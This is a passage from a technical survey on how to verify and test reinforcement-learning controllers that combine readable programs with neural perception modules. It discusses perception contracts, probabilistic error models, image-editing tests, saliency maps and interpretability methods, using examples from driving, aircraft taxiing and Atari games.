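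The smoothness theorem remains true, but it rarely applies. It requires the sizes of six changes between estimates to total less than 0.006. Even if the engine runs at a constant speed, noise makes each change about 0.011 on average, so six total about 0.068. The total would be below 0.006 in only about six of every million steps. To bring the average total down to 0.006, the standard deviation of the errors would have to fall below 0.0009.

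Other errors affect the command much less. An estimator that always reads 0.01 too high shifts the command by only 0.04, because the large third term depends on the difference between two readings, which cancels the offset. Errors that persist from one step to the next partly cancel in the same way, and a correlation of 0.9 between successive errors reduces the standard deviation of the command's error from 0.72 to about 0.23.

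The acceleration program uses TrackPos only to select the target, so an error of any size can at worst select the wrong branch, which shifts the command by about 0.16. This limit does not apply to steering, because the steering program reads only TrackPos.

A designer can tell from the program, before building an RPM estimator, that its estimates need to be consistent from step to step but can have a small constant offset. Average error, the usual measure of accuracy, doesn't distinguish inconsistency from a constant offset. The designer still can't tell from the program what errors the estimator will make.

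### Blocked sensors

Verma and colleagues also tested how the programs cope with faulty sensors. They chose RPM and TrackPos because the programs depend on them, and blocked each reading with a fixed probability. A blocked sensor returned an empty value. The table gives the distance each policy drove before it crashed, in metres:

| Track | Probability of blocking | Neural policy | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
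| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 | 1,976 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 | 200 |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 | 1,477 |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 | 287 |

The program drove much farther in every case. The neural policy received 27 other sensors that still worked, but it crashed almost immediately.

This is good evidence that the program tolerates missing inputs, but an empty value is easy to handle because the system can detect it. A learned detector can also return a plausible but wrong number. The SCoBots noise test did include wrong positions, but only for neural agents. Nobody seems to have tested the TORCS program with noisy estimates of RPM, and the calculation above suggests that it would perform badly.

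### Bounding the estimator's error

The simplest way to extend a proof to perception is to assume a limit on the perception error. If no RPM estimate is off by more than ε, the acceleration command is off by at most 101.6ε, plus 0.16 if the program may choose the wrong branch. With the correct branch, an ε of 0.005 keeps the command error to about 0.5. The proof is then complete if the limit holds for every image the camera could take. Testing can show that the limit fails, but can't show that it holds for untested images.

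One line of research tries to prove such limits by analysing the network itself. Most of these methods consider every image whose pixels differ from a given image by no more than a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that this misses the structure of real changes. When a car moves slightly to the left, many pixels change a lot, but geometry determines how they change together. Their method works out which images each state of the system can produce, allowing for uncertain geometry, and then encloses all the states that the system can reach. They prove that the enclosure is sound and demonstrate the method on benchmark control tasks.

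The proof assumes a correct model of how states produce images, and that assumption is hard to satisfy outdoors. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) add in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that network verification generally works only for networks of modest size, and that realistic sensors are hard to model under changing conditions such as weather.

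### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which feature values the front end may return for each true state of the world. The designer then proves, without analysing the network, that the system stays safe whenever the front end returns only those values.

To state this exactly, let s be the true state, such as a car's position and heading, and let e be the conditions, such as light and weather. Let x(s, e) be the resulting image and f(s, a) the next state after action a. Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, a contract M gives a set of permitted values M(s) for each state and must meet two conditions:

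- Conformance: g(x(s, e)) is in M(s) for every s in R and every e in the chosen range of conditions.
- Correctness: f(s, P(z)) is in R for every s in R and every z in M(s).

If correctness and conformance both hold, a system that starts in R stays there. Because correctness involves only the program and the physics, a computer can often prove it. In practice, researchers measure conformance, which involves only the front end and the camera, on sample images.

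A contract guarantees safety but may not determine what a feature means. In Pong, a contract for the one-line rule could allow any values of ball_y and paddle_y, as long as ball_y < paddle_y whenever the ball is actually above the paddle. The squared positions discussed earlier would meet this contract.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) builds such contracts for a simulated car that finds its lane with LaneNet, a neural network for detecting lane markings. LaneNet's output yields two values, the distance d from the middle of the lane and the difference ψ between the car's heading and the lane's. The controller is as short as many programmatic policies. It steers by ψ + arctan(K · d / v), up to a maximum angle, where v is the speed and K is a constant.

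Hsieh and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and headings into between 40 and 160 cells and collected at least 300 simulated images for each. For each cell, they fitted a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's typical output from the true values. They then searched for the output closest to this prediction that would make the controller increase the car's tracking error, and permitted only outputs closer than that. They used CBMC, a tool that checks C code, to verify the controller with any permitted output as its input.

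The proof covers this stand-in for LaneNet, and Hsieh and colleagues tested how often the real network agrees with it. With the finest cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's outputs fell inside the permitted set in some cells, and almost none did in others. The worst cells included those where the car was nearly centred and straight. There the error can hardly shrink any further, so the requirement that it never grow leaves almost no room for imprecision. They argue that these failures matter less because the car is already where it should be. They also warn against reading the percentages as probabilities of safety, because they sampled their test images evenly rather than in the proportions a car would meet on a real road.

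The contracts' linear formulas also give a readable description of how LaneNet tends to err in each part of the lane. If a contract is accurate, a reader could understand much of the system from the program and the contract. The differences between the contract and the network would remain opaque.

### Using a contract while the car is driving

A contract starts from the true state, which isn't available while a car is driving, so Miao and colleagues reverse it. Given the detector's output, they estimate the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the true state were the most dangerous one in the set that lies in R. They prove that this keeps the system in R if the set always contains the true state, and if an action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

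The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. YOLO v8n detected the other car, and LaneNet detected the lane. Three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather gave 54 scenarios. With true values from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54. With the detectors, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased driving time in those cases by 2.8% on average.

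Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the estimated set didn't contain the true state. They had learned the sets from about 5,000 recorded pairs of true states and detector outputs, and on test data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem requires 100%, so the 2026 system has no guarantee despite its strong experimental results. Miao and colleagues expect any method that learns the sets from data to have the same problem.

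The effect of the correction also depended on the controller. With the detectors alone, all three controllers failed in the same 15 scenarios. The correction prevented all 15 failures for a simple geometric controller, 12 for a controller similar to one used by Hsieh and colleagues, and six for one that steers towards a point farther along the lane. The detectors were identical, so these results agree with the TORCS calculation that the harm from a perception error depends on the program that uses it.

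The method makes the controller harder to read. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of answers because its weights are random, produces the sets of possible states. The controller now uses the output of two kinds of network, and anyone explaining a sudden turn has to account for both.

Designers can also look for a contract without data from the detector. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes at first that the network's estimates may be arbitrarily wrong, and derives the requirements for perception from the rest of the system. Its example is an experimental Boeing system that keeps aeroplanes on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its heading relative to the line. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more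 than 35 degrees from it. TaxiNet's outputs always lie within these limits, so a plane that has left the taxiway would still appear to be on it.

### Probabilistic models of the detector

A contract is of little help when the detector sometimes violates it. Watson and colleagues point out that contracts can't be used to quantify the danger in that case. Probabilistic models can, because they replace the detector with a table of how often it makes each mistake.

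Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, made such a table for TaxiNet from 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three. Of the 7,035 images taken with the plane pointing straight along the taxiway, TaxiNet classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as heading left and 2.1% as heading right. When the plane was on the centre line, TaxiNet placed it there 84.2% of the time, to the right 14.8% and to the left 1.0%.

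The controller consists of nine readable rules. For example, if the plane seems to be on the centre line and heading left, it turns right. Combining the rules with the table shows that a plane exactly where it should be continues straight in about 61% of cases, turns right in 27% and turns left in 12%. In the simplified model of the plane's movement, two right turns in a row from this position exceed the heading limit. After the first right turn, the second has a probability of 3.7%, so the plane breaks the limit within two decisions about 1% of the time. The rules are sensible and the errors come entirely from the estimates, but the rules determine which combinations of errors are dangerous.

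PRISM, which calculates such probabilities exactly, covers 30 decisions in less than a tenth of a second, whatever the network's size. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that looks for signs of error in TaxiNet's internal values. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on headings rose from 70% to 76% among them. When an image fails the check, the system takes another picture, and it stops after several failures in a row. This lowered the calculated risk.

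The calculation is exact, but Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images represent the conditions in which the plane will operate, and that these conditions don't change. They calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but this took so long that they could cover only four decisions. Their model also draws a new error at every step, whereas a shadow on the taxiway could mislead TaxiNet in the same way for many frames. Persistent errors are often harder for a controller to handle, though the TORCS program is an exception.

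Watson and colleagues show how much the choice of images matters. They separated the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that accuracy on headings was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. They then calculated the risk of an error over two periods of 20 steps each, for a plane that starts on the centre line and pointing straight at least 90% of the time:

| Light in the two periods | Worst-case probability of an error |
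|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Both kinds of image pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for the dark, so a regulator who saw only this figure would misjudge the risk in both conditions. An airport could cut the risk without changing the network or the rules by allowing the system to run only in bright light.

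They also bound the risk when nobody knows the order in which conditions will occur. Suppose that a plane starting anywhere within a certain range of positions faces a risk of at most ε in each period, whatever the light, and that if it gets through the period safely, it is again within this range. The risk over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 3%, the limit over ten periods is about 26%. The bound isn't tight, but it holds for any mixture of the conditions. An expert has to list those conditions beforehand and collect images for each, so the bound accounts for fog only if someone included it.

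## Testing the perception module and the program together

A table of TaxiNet's mistakes gives the probability that the network gets the plane's heading wrong, but not what in the image causes the error. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time and observing how the system responds. In a system of the form action = P(g(x)), testers can change the image x or the features z = g(x).

### Setting a feature by hand

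In the simplest experiment, the tester bypasses the front end by overwriting one feature, leaves the others unchanged and runs the program. For the one-line Pong rule, the tester might hold paddle_y at 110 and sweep ball_y from 34 to 190. The program should move the paddle up when ball_y is below 110 and down otherwise.

Anyone who has read the program can predict this result, so a different result means that the running system differs from the program as written. For example, the code that sends actions to the game may have swapped two of them, or a neural side channel may influence the action without passing through the named values.

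A value set by hand can contradict the other inputs. If a program reads both ball_y and the distance between ball and paddle, changing ball_y alone leaves the old distance in place. The tester should overwrite the object's position before the relation extractor runs, so that the extractor computes distances and speeds from the new position.

Programs with memory need more careful testing. In the TORCS acceleration program, raising RPM from 0.35 to 0.36 for a single step lowers the command by 0.53 in that step and raises it by 0.49 in the next. A lasting rise has almost no effect after the first step, as with the constant offset discussed earlier. The one-step change therefore shows how the program reacts to a sudden change, not how it drives at the higher engine speed.

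### Moving one object in the image

To test the front end, the tester edits one object in the image and records the change in every feature:

D_ij = g_j(x_i) − g_j(x)

where x_i is the frame after edit i and g_j is the j-th feature. If an edit moves the ball down by 40 pixels, ball_y should rise by 40 and everything unrelated to the ball should stay the same.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose a network reads the agent's paddle correctly but mixes two objects when it estimates the ball's height:

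ball_y = 0.6 × (ball's true height) + 0.4 × (height of the opponent's paddle)

In ordinary play the opponent's paddle stays close to the ball, so the error in ball_y is small. If the paddle is 5 pixels from the ball, ball_y is off by 2. In the frame below, the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at 100 and the agent's paddle is at 110.

| Edit (invented data) | ball_y | Correct ball_y | paddle_y | Action | Correct action |
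|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 110 | up | up |
| Ball 40 pixels lower | 124 | 140 | 110 | down | down |
| Agent's paddle 40 pixels lower | 100 | 100 | 150 | up | up |
| Opponent's paddle 20 pixels lower | 108 | 100 | 110 | up | up |
| Opponent's paddle 40 pixels lower | 116 | 100 | 110 | down | up |
| Different score on display | 100 | 100 | 110 | up | up |

The fault is clear in the ball_y column. Moving the ball by 40 pixels changes ball_y by only 24, and moving the opponent's paddle changes it by 16 when it should not change at all. The action is wrong in only one row.

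An edit can change more than the tester intends. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and distinguish it from distortions, which alter pixels without altering the state of the game. Suppose the front end reads the last four frames and the tester moves the ball 40 pixels in only the newest one. The ball then seems to have jumped in a single step, so any feature for its speed will change too. Moving the ball by the same amount in all four frames avoids this.

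The result can also depend on the frame. If a detector falls back on the opponent's paddle only when it can't see the ball, the table will show no dependence on the paddle in any frame where the ball is visible. The tester therefore also needs frames with the ball hidden, and should average the absolute values of the changes so that +16 in one frame and −16 in another don't cancel.

### Edits that should not affect the action

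The tester can also change only things the program has no name for, such as the background, the displayed score or, in the repaired Pong program, the opponent's paddle. The true values of the named quantities don't change, so the action shouldn't either. If the action does change, the system is responding to something that doesn't appear in the program. Unlike the locality tests for concept predictors, this experiment tests the front end and the program together.

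However, the program's thresholds can hide a fault in the perception module. In the invented example, moving the opponent's paddle by 20 pixels shifts ball_y by 8, but the action doesn't change because the ball and the agent's paddle are 10 pixels apart. The opponent's paddle would have to move at least 25 pixels to reveal the fault in this frame, or at least 5 if the gap were 2 pixels. Testers can look for frames with small gaps, or record the features along with the action.

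A changed action isn't always a fault. If a program takes the detector's confidence as an input, an edit that partly covers the ball may rightly make the program more cautious. An unchanged action is evidence only about the edits that testers tried.

### Why gradients fail for programs with thresholds

Differentiating the system would be cheaper than editing images, since a single calculation covers every pixel. By the chain rule,

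∂action/∂x = P′(g(x)) · g′(x)

This works for INSIGHT's formulas, which are smooth. But the Pong rule outputs 1 ("up") when ball_y < paddle_y and 0 ("down") otherwise, so its derivative is zero except where the two values are equal, where it doesn't exist. The product is therefore zero for every pixel, and an importance map based on it would be blank whether the detector is perfect or follows the opponent. The same is true of any decision tree.

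One workaround replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, σ(k · (paddle_y − ball_y)), which rises from 0 to 1 with a steepness set by k. At a gap of 10 pixels, the slope is about 0.00005 for k = 1 and 0.02 for k = 0.1. The slope therefore changes more than 400-fold with the choice of k, a constant the program doesn't contain. In a tree with several branches, k would also affect which branch seems to matter most.

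A tester can still differentiate the front end alone, because its output, ball_y, varies continuously. But a gradient describes the effect of making a pixel slightly brighter or darker. Moving the ball changes some pixels completely from ball to background and others from background to ball, and a network may respond quite differently to that. The tester can measure this response by editing the image to move the ball.

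### Importance maps for a front end

A tester can check an importance map for a single feature because they know in advance what it should look like. A map for ball_y, for example, should mark the ball. A map for a whole policy cannot be checked this way, as the sensible-looking maps of Pong agents showed.

Reinforcement learning researchers have rarely tested the claims they base on importance maps. In 2019, Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had supported with such maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

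Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the state of the game. According to a popular account of Breakout, agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. Saliency maps are indeed bright around the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact, the brightness around it fell if the tunnel moved left and rose if it moved right. The brightness evidently depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

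Their second case came from Amidar, a maze game in which the saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency maps looked much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the map's brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The agent would have failed the test with irrelevant edits, and the maps were of little use for predicting which edits would hurt its performance.

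In the third case, the maps seemed to mark enemies near the player more strongly. Measurements showed no such relationship, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on the maps.

These experiments used one kind of neural agent in two games, and the maps were for whole policies. Maps for a single named coordinate might do better, but nobody seems to have run the same checks on them. For now, a map is best used to decide which rows to add to a table of edits. For example, if the map for ball_y highlights the opponent's paddle, the tester should move that paddle first.

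### Altered games beyond Pong

HackAtari, the tool that produced Pong's lazy opponent, supplies edits for many other games. Blüml and colleagues used it to test agents in 17 games under 50 configurations, with about 1,500 playthroughs per agent. They presented the work at two workshops in 2025.

Some of Blüml and colleagues' changes only recolour objects, so the true positions stay the same. Others change how the game behaves, usually to make it easier. The table gives scores before and after each change for an agent that sees the screen, one that sees objects as white boxes, one that reads a list of named values, and SCoBots. It also gives human scores where people were tested.

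| Change | Screen | White boxes | Named values | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 | 8 → 10 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,230 → 2,230 | – |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
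| Frostbite, ice floes in easier positions | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Recolouring comes close to the test in which the action should not change, and the agent that sees the screen failed it badly. All six neural agents did, scoring between 77 and 99 in ordinary Boxing and between −7 and −1 when the player was red.

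Recolouring did not affect the agents with named values, but their object lists came from the console's memory, so the result is not evidence about learned perception. It would probably have broken OCAtari's vision method, and a neural detector trained only on the usual colours might fail too.

The changes in behaviour were harder on the object-based agents. In Frostbite, the object-based agent lost 98% of its score, while people scored more than five times as much as in the ordinary game. The list of named values that the agent read was as accurate as before, so the fault lies in the policy. Blüml and colleagues state that the object-based agents differ only in their inputs, so the SCoBots column presumably shows neural policies too. A distilled tree might have shown a reader what went wrong, as one did in Pong.

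Neural agents benefited from some changes. IMPALA, for example, scored about five times as much in StarGunner when the flying enemies stood still. Among the agents in the table, only SCoBots gained from stationary cars in Freeway. Kangaroo shows why the score in the ordinary game matters, since an agent that scores zero there can't do worse in an altered version.

Together, the two kinds of change can help locate a fault. If recolouring lowers a system's score and the program reads only positions, the front end is at fault. If a change in the game's behaviour lowers the score, the tester should rerun the altered game with ground-truth objects. If the score then recovers, the detector caused the drop, and if it stays low, the program has a problem.

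### Looking inside a small vision encoder

Edits can show that the opponent's paddle affects ball_y, but not where in the network the influence enters. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, might show where. Researchers developed most of its current methods on language models, which are far larger than the front end of a typical Atari agent. The encoder in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), for instance, turns each screen into 3,136 unnamed numbers.

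#### Probing

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's internal values, fitted to predict a quantity the researcher already knows. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learn to predict the next frames of a game. It used 10,000 frames per game, with true positions taken from the console's memory, and measured R², the share of a quantity's variance that the probe explains. For IRIS in Breakout, R² was above 0.99 for the paddle, 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and 0.58 for its vertical position. In Pong, the best linear probes reached 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

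The Pong result may not show that these networks locate the ball. In Delfosse and colleagues' recordings, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, so a probe could predict the ball's height just as well from a network that encoded only the paddle. Probing the same network on games with a lazy opponent would distinguish the two possibilities.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Zhang tested this in Breakout by shifting IRIS's internal values along the direction the probe had learned. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. But larger shifts in almost any direction would probably do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

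Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a more careful procedure on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, they used probes to predict from the agent's internal values which way it would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. The smallest probes had only 160 weights. Probes that read the board itself did far worse, so the information was probably in the agent rather than worked out by the probe. Bush and colleagues could then steer the agent by changing its internal plan.

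Their agent received a symbolic board, so the study concerns hidden planning rather than perception, but the procedure would also suit a perception module. A tester could probe the network that computes ball_y for the height of the opponent's paddle, shift the network's internal values along the direction the probe finds, and check whether ball_y moves more than it does for random shifts of the same size.

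#### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a network into another. In the invented Pong example, the tester would run the front end on the original frame and on a copy with the opponent's paddle 40 pixels lower, then rerun the original frame with one internal value replaced by its value from the edited frame's run. If ball_y moves from 100 towards 116, the paddle's position affects ball_y partly through that internal value.

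A full sweep needs one run per internal value, which takes a lot of compute for large models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers therefore use gradients to estimate the effects and confirm the most promising ones with exact patches. A small encoder may not need this approximation. If each run takes 2 milliseconds, the time INSIGHT needs for a whole step of Pong, patching 3,136 values one by one takes about six seconds per pair of frames.

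*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) reviews warnings that patching results depend on the pair of inputs, the size of the patched unit and the outcome measure, and that they show the unit's contribution in one set-up without explaining the whole algorithm. The outcome measure is easy to choose for a perception module, because the change in ball_y, in pixels, is an obvious one.

#### Sparse autoencoders

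A network can store more quantities than it has internal values by spreading each quantity over many of them. Researchers call this superposition, and it leaves a single internal value with no clear meaning. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these quantities. It learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each list of internal values from only a few of them. Training needs no labels, so the method could reveal influences on ball_y that nobody thought to probe for.

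Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained one on the internal values of a game-playing agent and compared the learned directions with human concepts, such as which shape the agent had selected. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used them because earlier researchers had struggled to intervene on what their probes found. It then used readable programs to study the network, training decision trees to identify which directions recorded a connection in the maze.

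The directions still need testing. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) switched off selected directions in robot policies during operation and compared the drop in success with the drop from switching off random directions. For part of its results, it concluded that the policies were broadly sensitive to such changes rather than selectively dependent on the directions that matched particular events. Labels can also be inaccurate. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a study of language models, examines directions whose activity varies with context or appears where their label doesn't fit. A direction labelled "ball" in a vision encoder could have the same grounding errors as ball_y.

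### Whether named features make an audit smaller

Auditing an end-to-end network by these methods is a lot of work. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders to study five robot policies, and related the features it found to about 80 concepts. It had to look for these concepts inside the networks, whereas the designer of a programmatic policy has a list of them from the start.

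A table of edits can be large, but people don't need to check most of it. Editing each of Seaquest's 180 input values once gives a table of 32,400 entries. If the values are independent of each other, only about 180 entries should differ from zero. A computer can fill in the table and flag any other nonzero entries. At 2 milliseconds per run, testing all 180 edits on 1,000 frames would take six minutes.

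A designer could attach probes to an end-to-end network and fill in the same table for their outputs, but the network doesn't have to act on what the probes read, so a clean table would be little evidence of how it acts. In P(g(x)), by contrast, an edit that leaves every feature unchanged can't change the action. This is the main advantage of the named interface, and a neural side channel removes it. Further training on reward also makes the table out of date.

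The perception module still receives the whole frame, as an end-to-end network does, so the interface doesn't reduce the number of possible images. The module can fail on any image that nobody tested. If 1,000 randomly chosen frames show no fault, the true rate of faulty frames could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The same limit applies to an end-to-end network.

The estimate of six minutes also assumes a simulator that can move objects and report their true positions. For a robot that sees a table through a camera, somebody has to move each cup and measure its position. If that takes two minutes per edit, 180 edits of one scene take six hours.
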